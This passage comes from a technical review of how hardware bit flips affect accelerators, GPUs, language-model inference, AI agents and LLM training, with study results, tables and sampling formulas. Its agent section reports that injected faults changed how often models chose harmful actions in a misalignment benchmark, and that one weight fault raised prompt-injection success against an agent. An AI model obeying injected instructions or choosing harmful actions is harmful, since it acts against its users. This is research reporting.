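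The simulated chip and programs were also much smaller than real ones. The team placed faults only in the multiprocessors, so the results don't cover the network that connects them or the second-level cache they share. Each program performed one kind of operation, whereas a neural network chains together thousands of operations, and later ones can hide an error or make it worse. NVIDIA's netlist isn't public and the paper doesn't name the product, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment. They mostly work with open designs such as NVDLA and Gemmini, an academic systolic array.

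### Simulating only part of the chip in detail

Simulating a whole chip at RTL is too slow for a large neural network, but a single transient fault directly affects only a small part of the calculation. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for systolic arrays that simulates only a small part at RTL. The network runs as ordinary software until it reaches the layer under test. The tool then multiplies one tile, a small block of the weights and activations, in an RTL simulation of the array, where it flips one bit. It puts the result back into the layer, and the software computes the network's final answer.

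Most of the speed-up comes from simulating only the array and leaving out the rest of the chip. For the first layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, simulating a complete chip with an 8-by-8 array took 76 minutes, while simulating the array alone took about six seconds. The average speed-up over five array sizes was 569-fold, though it fell to 199-fold for a 64-by-64 array, which makes up more of the chip. Because the tool also sends only one tile to the RTL simulation, complete experiments on ten networks took 6% longer on average than injecting faults purely in software.

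The tool can also inject faults that have no software counterpart. Each cell in Gemmini has a control signal that makes it take over the sum from the cell above. If a fault switches this signal on during a calculation, the error travels down the whole column, so cells in the top rows need protection most. On random matrix multiplications, the tool gave exactly the same wrong outputs as an older, slower tool. It doesn't cover permanent faults, or faults in the memories and controllers around the array.

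Engineers can also speed up testing by building the accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can rewire, and injecting the faults there. The FPGA system in *Late Breaking Result* (2025) ran 217 complete inferences per second on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The software simulator used for comparison ran just two layers 5.8 times per second.

*FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) describes an earlier method that needs no RTL. It relies on the fact that the flip-flops in an accelerator's data path mostly hold values that also exist in the software, such as weights, activations and sums. The schedule of the calculation determines which outputs use each value. The method uses this schedule and a block diagram to calculate a flip-flop's "reuse factor", the largest number of outputs that a bit flip lasting one clock cycle can corrupt. In NVDLA, an error in a weight on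 its way into the on-chip memory affects every output in the layer that uses that weight, while an error in a finished sum affects only one output.

These predictions matched the results of 60,000 RTL injections exactly for the data path and closely for the control logic. The team then ran 46 million injections in software and estimated that the unprotected flip-flops alone would cause more than 9.5 failures per billion hours, compared with an automotive limit of 0.2. Tonetto and colleagues point out that the method substitutes random values for the effects of some control faults and has been validated only on designs like NVDLA.

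### Whether software-level estimates can be trusted

FIdelity works because an accelerator's schedule is regular. GPUs are less predictable, and researchers disagree about how much software-level fault injection can show about them. Yang and colleagues compared two measures of how vulnerable a program is to transient faults.

The architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) is the probability that a flip in a random bit of the hardware will affect the program. To estimate it, the team flipped bits in a simulated GPU and counted how many runs ended in an SDC, a timeout or a DUE. For a hardware structure *h*, such as the register file,

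$$\text{AVF}(h) = \big(P_{\text{SDC}} + P_{\text{timeout}} + P_{\text{DUE}}\big) \times D(h)$$

The simulator can flip bits only in registers that the program is using, so the measured failure rate must be multiplied by *D*, the fraction of registers in use. If 20% of the flips cause a failure and the program uses a quarter of the registers, the architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) is 5%. Shared memory needs the same correction, but caches need none, so their *D* is 1. The AVF of the whole chip is the average over its structures, weighted by their size in bits.

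The software vulnerability factor (SVF) is the probability that a flip in the result of one executed instruction will affect the run. Unlike the AVF, it requires no model of the hardware, so the team could measure it on a real GPU. This took 10 machine-days, compared with 1,258 for the AVF.

The SVF values were far higher, up to about 75%, while the AVF values stayed below about 5%. Yang and colleagues don't count this gap as an error, because the two probabilities refer to different events. They object that the SVF doesn't reliably rank programs by vulnerability. The two measures ranked 23 of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 programs (42%) in opposite order, and guessing would do so for about 50%. One program, LUD, had silent errors in 74% of the software-level injections but hardly any in the hardware-level ones, so an engineer who relied on the SVF might spend effort protecting the wrong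 program.

The measures disagree partly because many hardware bits hold nothing useful at a given moment, so a flip there is harmless, while the SVF counts only flips in live data. A cache may also discard a corrupted copy before the program reads it. But a flip in a cached result that the program never reads again goes straight into the final output. The team saw the effect of this when they ran every calculation three times and took a majority vote. Voting eliminated silent errors according to the SVF, but according to the AVF a considerable number remained, and they became more common in one part of one program.

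Yang and colleagues call the AVF the "ground truth", which is too strong. Their AVF covers registers, shared memory and caches, but not arithmetic units or control logic. Many real GPUs protect those memories with error-correcting codes, which the team deliberately left out to study an unprotected design. Flipping a bit in an instruction's result, however, is a reasonable imitation of an arithmetic fault. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the two measures covering different faults. The simulator is also unofficial, and the software tests ran on a similar but not identical GPU. The team expects this to change the numbers only marginally and the rankings not at all.

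ENFOR-SA offers a cleaner comparison, because both sets of faults affect the same networks and the same kind of calculation. On average, software injection changed the network's answer in 2.98% of runs, and RTL injection in 0.55%. The ranking changed here too. Of two image classifiers, DeiT-T appeared nearly four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 in software (9.95% against 2.67%), but was slightly less vulnerable at RTL (0.91% against 1.00%).

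Software injection can understate the danger of faults as well as exaggerate it. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of simulating permanent faults in software. One changes a network's weights directly, while the other, which is closer to the hardware, rewrites the GPU's instructions so that a register or arithmetic unit behaves as if one of its bits were stuck. Changing single weights caused wrong classifications in at most 10% of cases and never caused a crash. With instruction-level faults, wrong classifications reached 31% and detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs) reached 47.5% in some tests. The ranking of three methods for protecting the networks also changed with the type of injection.

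The more detailed tests took about 96 hours and the simpler ones 3 hours, although the simpler ones ran on a more powerful computer. Because software-level results can be too high or too low, a fixed correction factor can't convert them into hardware failure rates. Yang and colleagues still consider them useful for quickly tracing how an error spreads through a program.

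## Injecting faults into a running neural network

Simulating a circuit is far too slow for a language model with billions of weights, so researchers who study how large models respond to faults usually change numbers inside the running program instead. This is fast enough for thousands of trials on complete tasks, but they have to decide for themselves which numbers a hardware fault would change, and how.

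### Changing weights and activations

A network's weights are in memory before it receives any input, so an injector can overwrite one directly. The activations exist only while the network runs. To reach them, tools for PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks, attach a "hook" to a layer, which is a function that PyTorch calls when the layer finishes its calculation. The hook receives the layer's output and flips a bit in one of the values before the network continues.

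PyTorchFI, a tool from 2020, works this way. In *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023), Gräfe, Sha and colleagues explain that a changed output can imitate a fault in the multiply-and-add circuit or in the register that holds its result. Their extension of PyTorchFI selects all the faults in advance and saves them to a file, so researchers can apply the same faults to a network before and after adding protection.

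An altered activation affects a single pass through the network. An altered weight stays wrong for every later input until someone restores it.

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) found that a network's resilience to faults depends on the number format, the values, the types of layer and how much the hardware reuses each value. In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) presented a fault injector whose results came within 12% of measurements on real hardware. Using it, they found that fault tolerance varied by orders of magnitude between models and between types of layer.

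### Faults in a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for every token in a "key-value cache". It then writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so a single wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the answer.

For *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) built LLMFI, an injector that can place a fault at any of these steps. They tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, a DeepSeek chat model and Google's Gemma, three open models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. The 13 tasks included multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In each run, they flipped one bit of one 16-bit number, either an activation or a weight. They ran every question ten times with different faults. The models always chose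 the most probable next token, so a fault-free run gave the same answer every time.

The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the three models on four of the tasks. ARC consists of science questions, BoolQ of yes-or-no questions, GSM8K of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval of programming problems.

| Fault | ARC | BoolQ | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.31 | 83.71 | 61.22 | 42.43 |
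| Activation, while processing the prompt | 75.73 | 82.81 | 60.39 | 40.18 |
| Activation, at the first output token | 73.41 | 79.47 | 59.97 | 38.48 |
| Activation, at a later token | 76.22 | 83.71 | 60.47 | 41.99 |
| Weight, from the prompt onwards | 74.93 | 82.05 | 59.29 | 38.23 |
| Weight, from the first output token | 75.82 | 83.12 | 59.02 | 37.43 |
| Weight, from a later token | 76.31 | 83.71 | 60.23 | 41.85 |

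The largest average losses were about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 on tasks that require a longer answer. Faults did the most harm during prompt processing and at the first output token. Faults in activations were usually most harmful at the first token.

The design of the tests explains part of this pattern. In a multiple-choice task the first token is the answer, so a later fault can hardly affect the score. In HumanEval the model may write up to 512 tokens, and some later faults probably struck after it had finished a short program. On GSM8K, where the model reasons before it answers, an activation fault at a later token still lowered the score by 0.75 points on average, compared with 1.25 points at the first. The figures also measure harm per fault, without accounting for how likely a fault is at each step. Generating the first token is a small part of a long run,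 so a particle arriving at a random moment will usually strike during another step.

Later tokens also differ in importance. For one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10 points at two. They suggest that at such steps the model generates something the rest of the solution depends on, such as a number it will use in a calculation.

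The position of the flipped bit mattered much more than the timing. These tests used float16, a 16-bit format with 1 sign bit, 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit, bit 14, multiplies or divides an ordinary value by 65,536. Activation flips in bit 14 during prompt processing cut Phi's accuracy on BoolQ questions from 84.00% to 62.79%. A random flip hits bit 14 one time in 16, so these flips alone would lower average accuracy by 1.3 points. The measured loss for random flips was also 1.3 points, which suggests that bit 14 causes nearly all the harm.

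Flips in the other positions gave accuracies between 80.46% and 92.89%. Since 92.89% is well above Phi's fault-free score, and a random fault is unlikely to improve a model's answers that much, differences of several points between bit positions may be noise. The 21-point loss from bit 14 is probably too large to be noise.

Huang and colleagues rank quantized integers as the most resilient number format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Much of this order is due to the range of the exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit in bfloat16 changes an ordinary value by a factor of 2^128. Float32 has the same exponent range, but a random flip is half as likely to hit its highest exponent bit because it has twice as many bits.

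The team also proposes a check that generates the first token twice and compares the results. It delayed the first token by 3.4% and caught 82% of the faults that reduced accuracy. It works best for transient faults, because a permanently faulty circuit may make the same mistake both times.

### Faults in GPU instructions

A hook can change only the values that a layer produces. On a real GPU, a fault may also corrupt a memory address or a register number. Chai, Liu and colleagues included such faults in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) by using NVBitFI, which intercepts a program's instructions as they run on the GPU and flips bits in the registers they use. They tested six small models on an NVIDIA A100, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to a Llama 3.2 model with 3.2 billion. They counted any change in the output tokens as an SDC, even if the answer was still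 correct.

On average, one flipped bit caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flipped bits did so in 85.6%. If each of the eight flips independently had a 21.7% chance of doing this, the rate would be 86%, so the faults don't seem to make one another worse.

Most of these failures were crashes. Flips in the lowest bits of a register crashed the program in about 17% of runs and silently changed the output in less than 1%. Most crashes with a known cause came from illegal memory accesses, which fits Esposito and colleagues' finding that changing weights alone never caused a crash. A reliability estimate based only on hooks may therefore leave out crashes, the most common type of failure.

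Silent errors came mainly from one bit, as they did with LLMFI. In a 32-bit floating-point number, bit 30 is the highest exponent bit, and flipping it changed the output in up to 24% of runs. In one case, a value of about 0.2 became 6.8 × 10^37 and distorted everything calculated from it. The team examined 200 silent errors and traced 89% to wrong numbers. In the other 11%, a wrong address made the program read from or write to the wrong place.

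The effect of a fault also depended on the type of instruction. Faults in integer instructions mostly caused crashes, because programs use them to calculate addresses, while floating-point instructions accounted for 59% of the silent errors. The instructions most likely to cause a failure, such as bit shifts, were rare. Floating-point additions and the tensor cores' matrix multiplications were among the most common instructions and among the least vulnerable.

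The two studies disagree about which layers need protection. Huang and colleagues found that faults did the most harm in the last three or four blocks of a model, where few later calculations remain to dampen an error. Chai and colleagues found that the larger Llama model had its highest error rate in the first layer, and that the GPT-2 models had weak layers scattered throughout. The studies used different models, and one measured accuracy at the first token while the other counted any changed token. An engineer would probably have to repeat the test on their own model before deciding which layers to protect.

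### Faults in AI agents

An agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. It takes an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. The loop gives it a chance to correct a mistake, but also lets a mistake affect the outside world. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) compared more than 2,400 fault-free runs with more than 4,300 faulty ones, 6,814 in all. For each faulty run, they picked one weight at random and flipped two of its bits. The weight stayed wrong for the whole run, while the tools and the rest of the software worked normally.

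The 218 tasks came from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, the model has to control devices in a smart home. AgentDojo tests agents that use tools, sometimes under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads. Agentic Misalignment puts the model in situations where it could choose a harmful action. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, and the team also tested Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B.

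On AgentDojo, the team looked at two kinds of error:

| Model | Token storms | Recovery | Malformed tool calls | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

In a token storm, the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. This produces no valid action, so the benchmark ends the run. After a malformed tool call, the agent can try again if it detects that nothing has changed or compares its call with the tool's description. The two Qwen models recovered about a quarter of the time. Rubey and colleagues don't report how often malformed calls occur in fault-free runs, so the faults may not have caused some of these calls, especially among the 61.4%.

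Over the three benchmarks, faults increased the number of tokens Qwen3.6 produced by 38.0%. The team attributes this increase to recovery from faults, but most of it came from runs that failed completely. Runs with token storms produced 96.0% of the extra tokens, and no agent on AgentDojo recovered from a token storm. Output grew most on HomeBench, by 51.3%, where the model has only one turn and so cannot try again. On AgentDojo, the only benchmark with several turns, it grew by 5.6%. Because the failed runs are so long and repetitive, a simple limit on repeated tokens might avoid much of the extra output.

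Other faults were harder to notice. The model sometimes wrote fluently and called a tool in the correct format but gave it a wrong number or sent a message to the wrong place. On HomeBench, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%.

Faults also changed how often the models chose a harmful action in Agentic Misalignment:

| Model | Fault-free runs | Faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
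| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

These results are weak evidence that hardware faults make a model more dangerous. The rate rose in Qwen3.6 and fell slightly in the other two models. The fault-free percentages are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that each model had only 18 fault-free runs. If so, the rise could easily be due to chance. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from the normal variation between runs.

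The average can also hide a harmful individual fault. On AgentDojo, the share of prompt injections that succeeded hardly changed on average in any of the models. The team then ran Qwen3.6 on the whole benchmark with one fault that had let an attack through. The success rate of attacks rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57.0% to 92.0% in a group of tasks that use the messaging service Slack. The model still completed its normal tasks about as often as before, so a test of ordinary performance would not have revealed the problem. Because the team chose this fault for its effect, the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

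### What two flipped bits represent

Rubey and colleagues flipped two bits because the error-correcting codes (ECC) in modern GPUs can correct only one. But the usual codes can detect two flipped bits, so if the flips happened in protected memory, the GPU would normally stop the program before the agent could use the faulty weight. The same codes would correct the single flipped weight bits in most of LLMFI's tests.

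The experiments apply to chips without ECC, or with ECC switched off, and may also apply if a faulty circuit corrupts a weight before the chip stores it. Huang and colleagues add that some storage inside a GPU lacks full ECC protection, and they defend the single flip as the smallest disturbance from which researchers can learn how errors spread. There is no particular reason in any of these cases to expect exactly two wrong bits in one weight, and in NVIDIA's circuit simulations a fault often corrupted many values in a regular pattern. The agent study therefore shows what can happen once a weight is wrong, but does not measure how often hardware faults corrupt weights.

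The number of flipped bits affects accuracy. Across the 13 tasks, Phi averaged 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.9% with two. The second flip more than doubled the drop in accuracy, which is roughly what one would expect if most of the harm comes from the highest exponent bit, because two flips are twice as likely to hit it.

### How many injections are enough

Phi has about 3.8 billion weights of 16 bits each, so there are 60.8 billion ways to flip a single bit in one of them. Nobody can try them all. Researchers inject a random sample and usually choose its size with a formula that Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Statistical Fault Injection*:

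$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{e^2(N-1)}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Here *n* is the number of injections and *N* the number of possible faults. The margin of error is *e*, and *t* depends on the desired confidence level (1.96 for 95%). The expected share of faults that cause a failure is *p*. Researchers who don't know *p* use 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

For Phi at 95% confidence and a margin of 1 percentage point, *t*²*p*(1 − *p*) is 3.8416 × 0.25 = 0.9604, and *e*²(*N* − 1) is 0.0001 × 60.8 billion, or about 6.08 million. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 6.33 million, and dividing 60.8 billion by that result gives about 9,604 injections.

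A larger model would need practically the same number of injections, because when *N* is very large, it cancels out and leaves *n* ≈ *t*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*². Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, calculated sample sizes for two image classifiers at 99% confidence. ResNet-20, with 17 million possible faults, needed 16,625 injections, and MobileNetV2, with 141 million, needed 16,639.

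A margin of 1 percentage point is useful if about a third of faults cause a failure, but it is almost useless for measuring a rate of one in 100,000, because the margin is a thousand times as large as the rate. At that rate, a sample of 9,604 injections would contain 0.1 failures on average, and about nine samples in ten would contain none. A sample without failures would also be quite likely if the true rate were one in 10,000, so researchers could not use it to distinguish the two rates. By the same formula, they would need about 38 million injections to measure a rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value, even if they already knew roughly what *p* was.

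Published results can have this problem even at much higher error rates. Chai and colleagues made 500 injections for each bit position and model, so a silent-error rate of 0.5% corresponds to two or three events. Their main finding about bit 30 is based on more than a hundred events per model for the most affected models, but the small differences between other bits are much less certain.

If failures are rare but not extremely rare, researchers can use fewer injections by updating *p* as they go. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues start with *p* = 0.5 and a wide margin of error, then use the observed failure rate to plan the next batch. In one example with ResNet-20, a first batch of 670 injections gave a failure rate of 1.32%. After 206 more, the estimate was 1.28%, with a margin of error just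 under 1 percentage point. Testing every possible fault gave a true rate of 1.16%. The fixed formula would have required 16,625 injections.

The iterative method avoids fewer injections when the margin is narrow. For a margin of 0.01 points, it still needed 5.3 million injections on ResNet-20, nearly a third of all possible faults. The method also needs some injections to cause failures. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a first batch of 670 injections would almost always contain none, and the formula would then give a measured margin of zero, as if the estimate were perfect.

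### Choosing where to inject

A sample large enough for a whole network may be far too small for its parts. In the network-wide sample for ResNet-20, only 27 of the 16,625 injections fell in the first layer. Ruospo and colleagues warn against using such a sample to rank layers or bits. They recommend stratified sampling, which divides the possible faults into groups, such as all flips of one bit position within one layer, and samples each group separately.

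Stratified sampling can also reduce the total number of injections. Suppose that flips in 90% of a layer's values never matter, while flips in the other 10% cause a failure half the time, so the overall failure rate is 5%. In a simple random sample, about nine out of ten injections test harmless faults. Researchers who know which values are harmless can inject only into the rest and multiply the measured failure rate by 0.1. They reach the same precision with one nineteenth as many injections.

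In practice, researchers have to guess in advance which faults matter. The "data-aware" method of Ruospo and colleagues measures how much flipping each bit changes the weights on average. It assigns a low *p* to bits that barely change them, which reduces the sample those bits need. The team checked the results by injecting every possible fault, which took 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 for MobileNetV2. On ResNet-20:

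| Sampling method | Injections | Average margin of error per layer |
|---|---|---|
| One sample for the network | 16,625 | 1.57 points |
| One sample per layer | 307,650 | 0.19 points |
| One sample per bit position in each layer, *p* = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 0.06 points |
| The same, with data-aware *p* | 207,837 | 0.08 points |

Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, go further by also considering the value that the fault changes. In a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping bit 30 turns 0 into 2, turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38 and turns 3 into almost 0. A method that treats all flips of bit 30 alike misses these differences. TreeFI uses them in four steps:

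1. It runs the network without faults and records how often each value occurs in each layer.
2. For every layer and bit position, it divides the values into intervals within which a flip causes a change of similar size. A regression tree, a simple statistical model that splits data into groups, finds the boundaries.
3. It gives each interval *k* a risk score *r* between 0 and 1, based on the size of the change, and makes the number of injections proportional to $W_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$, where *W* is the share of values in the interval. Common intervals get more injections, and so do those whose outcome is hardest to predict.
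4. It injects the faults, measures the failure rate in each interval and adds up the rates, each multiplied by *W*.

The last step corrects for the uneven sampling, so a poor risk score mainly makes the estimate less precise, as long as every interval that matters receives enough injections.

The team tested the method on ResNet8, which is small enough that they could try all 9.4 million activation faults in the experiment. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and took 28 minutes, while the data-aware method needed 740,354 and took more than seven hours. TreeFI's average errors were within the 1-point target, and it identified the same most vulnerable bits and layers as the exhaustive test. For activation faults, it needed 44.9 times fewer injections on average across five networks, and 72.1 times fewer in the best case. For weight faults, it needed 11.2 times fewer on average across three networks.

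The saving on weights is probably the fairer comparison, because the data-aware method was designed for weights and works less well on activations. The saving also depends on TreeFI's settings, and it fell to 5.9-fold for one network with the most cautious settings in the main activation tests. In a separate trial of 88 combinations of settings on ResNet8, 28 missed the 1-point target for at least one bit and layer, mostly because they concentrated too many injections in a few intervals.

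Bires and colleagues have tested TreeFI only on image classifiers and on single bit flips in 32-bit numbers, though they expect it to work with the shorter formats that language models use. They aimed for a margin of error of 1 percentage point, which is far too wide to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000.

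## What hardware faults do to the training of a language model

A transient fault during training can change the model's weights, which every later calculation uses, whereas the same fault while a finished model is answering a question can spoil only that answer.

### How an error gets into the weights

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times:

1. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. The loss measures how far the predictions were from the actual text.
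2. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers and calculates a gradient for every weight. The gradient shows how a small change in the weight would change the loss.
3. If several chips hold copies of the model and process different text, they average their gradients. An error on one chip therefore reaches every copy.
4. The optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, uses the average to change each weight slightly.

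Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for each weight. Leaving out some small corrections, a weight *w* with gradient *g* at step *t* changes like this:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the changes, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With *β*₁ = 0.9, a wrong gradient still has 35% of its initial effect on *m* ten steps later. With *β*₂ = 0.999, it has 37% of its initial effect on *v* after 1,000 steps, and a large *v* makes later changes to the weight smaller. A single error can therefore affect many updates.

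Most developers also use gradient clipping, which scales down the whole gradient if its overall size (norm) exceeds a limit. This contains most large errors, but Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that if a corrupted value makes the norm infinite, clipping multiplies every gradient by zero. That step's computation is wasted, and Adam moves the weights using only its earlier averages. When they switched clipping off, a single corrupted gradient made Adam's *v* infinite and the affected weights stopped changing.

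The loss can also return to normal after an error as later steps apply correct gradients, although the weights will usually differ from those of a fault-free run.

### Training on defective machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues at Harvard and Amazon studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail after customers had used them for training. The team paired each server with a healthy one and ran the same training on both. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy servers gave identical results, so any difference between the two servers in a pair came from the defective hardware.

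Errors build up during training, so the team compared the servers at three levels:

- **One submodule.** After each attention block or feed-forward block, the two main parts of a layer, they compared the results and overwrote the defective server's values with the correct ones. The model had half the layers of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.
- **One optimizer step.** Using the full number of layers, they compared the gradients after each step and then copied the healthy server's weights to the defective one.
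- **A longer period.** They let both servers train for 2,500 steps without any correction.

The table shows the first two levels for six of the servers.

| Server | Wrong values in attention outputs (forward pass) | Largest gradient error, relative to the correct norm |
|---|---|---|
| Node 11 | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Node 10 | 0.48% | 1.0% |
| Node 1 | 0.0016% | 3.7% |
| Node 9 | 0.0011% | 1.7% |
| Node 14 | 0.0000000065% | 3.7% |
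| Node 2 | None | 0.2% |

The errors came in bursts, with long periods in which every result was correct. Some individual values had extremely large relative errors, reaching the trillions in the backward pass on Node 9. A relative error can be that large when the correct value is close to zero, and Node 9's whole gradient was never off by more than 1.7%.

The measurements also seem to have suppressed some faults. Comparing results after every submodule slows the accelerators down, and many defects appear only under heavy load. Node 14 made very few errors during these comparisons, but its gradients were wrong at every step when the team compared the servers only once per step.

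At the third level, the loss curves of all 15 defective servers were nearly identical to the healthy server's, but their weights drifted steadily away from the correct values. Node 13 made no errors until step 450 and then began to drift quickly. Most servers drifted at a similar speed, even though their error rates differed by many orders of magnitude. Ma and colleagues conclude that the faults only push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface (the loss as a function of the weights) then drives the paths apart.

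The team also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an already trained model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, for a total of 90 runs on the defective servers. In 28 of these, the resulting model gave exactly the same answers as the one from the healthy server. In two, both on Node 6, accuracy fell to zero, compared with 91% and 87% on the healthy server. Guessing would have scored higher, so the model had probably stopped producing valid answers. In one of the two runs, the loss jumped shortly before training ended. Runs on other servers had similar jumps earlier and recovered.

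In the remaining runs, accuracy stayed close to normal. Ma and colleagues report that the faults changed no more answers than shuffling the training data differently did. Excluding the two failed runs, their results support this on five of the six question sets. On the sixth, a set of school science questions called ScienceQA, reshuffling changed 14.6% of answers. Faults on six servers changed more than that, including 21.5% on one of them. The comparison is rough because the team tried only one other shuffling.

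### When training is less stable

Three members of the team, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), then examined what makes the faults harmful in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*. They trained language models on 12 defective servers, usually for 5,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.0005, the worst server finished with a loss only 0.17% above that of the healthy server. With a rate of 0.005, training diverged on one server, meaning that the loss rose and did not recover, and five servers finished clearly worse than the healthy one. On healthy hardware, the higher rate gave the lowest loss of the three rates tested, so developers who choose settings for the best result may also be choosing the ones most sensitive to faults.

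Training was most vulnerable at the start. When the team used the same high learning rate but started from a healthy model saved at step 2,000, the worst server's loss was only 0.05% above normal.

Errors also depended on model size. Node 10 made none with the standard model but produced NaN with a much wider one. A wider model may use the chip more intensively and so trigger the defect, or it may produce more extreme values that a fault can turn into NaN. Skipping the steps with NaN didn't stop training from diverging, because the gradients had already begun to explode. Limiting the size of each individual gradient narrowed the gap between healthy and defective servers in other tests, but didn't prevent NaN on Node 10.

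### Bit flips in matrix instructions

In fault injection, researchers choose the fault. Altenbernd and colleagues intercepted the instructions that multiply matrices on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, flipped one bit of an input and restored it after the instruction finished. They call these faults intermittent because the same bit can flip again in later steps, but each flip behaves like a transient error. They trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights.

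Only bit flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss, and almost all the harmful ones occurred in the backward pass. There, a flip could raise the gradient norm from its usual value of about 2 to between 100 and 10^19. Faults in the forward pass sometimes caused jumps in the training loss that disappeared immediately.

For one harmful bit in the backward pass, the team varied how often the fault occurred. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of 4.30 without faults:

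| Fault frequency | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 |

They also trained models for 10,000 steps with a fault about every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. The loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model (12 runs), from 3.25 to 3.37 in the middle one (six runs) and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest (three runs). On average, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. The team chose the bits and calculations where faults had done the most harm, so this isn't an estimate for a typical fault. The faults were also far more frequent than in production. Google estimated one SDC event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

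### Permanent and intermittent faults

In LLM-PRISM, Tyagi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million weights on 16 GPUs and corrupted the results of one GPU, using error patterns from their circuit simulations of NVIDIA's H100. The fault occurred in each step with a fixed probability, which was 1 for a permanent fault that always causes errors and as low as 0.001 for an intermittent one. They did 7,664 complete training runs.

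Depending on the model and number format, 57–76% of the runs finished with a normal perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss. The team counted a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value as normal, because fault-free runs varied by that much. The smaller model gave these results:

| Number format | Normal perplexity | Changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
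| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format and float16 as the least. This ranking holds for the quality of models from runs that finish, but FP8 runs crash most often and float16 runs least often. A crash wastes computing time, whereas a bad model from a finished run may go unnoticed, so the safer format depends on what developers check after training.

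Faults in up to 1% of training steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, and harm began to appear at 5%. Even with a fault in every step, the float16 models had a median perplexity of 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults. But the worst 5% of these runs had perplexities of at least 192. As on the defective servers, faults early in training did more damage.

Some runs had a normal loss curve while their weights drifted further and further from those of fault-free runs. Models from such runs scored lower on two language tests. But small differences in scores are hard to attribute to a fault. In Ma and colleagues' study, reshuffling the data on a healthy server raised accuracy on ScienceQA from 84.2% to 87.9%.

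Many training programs skip a step if the loss becomes NaN. This check prevented many crashes, but some float16 runs still finished with a perplexity about 600% above normal.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied transient errors by training two models, one with 124 million weights and one with 135 million. In 1% of the steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values in one part of a layer. They measured the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end of training.

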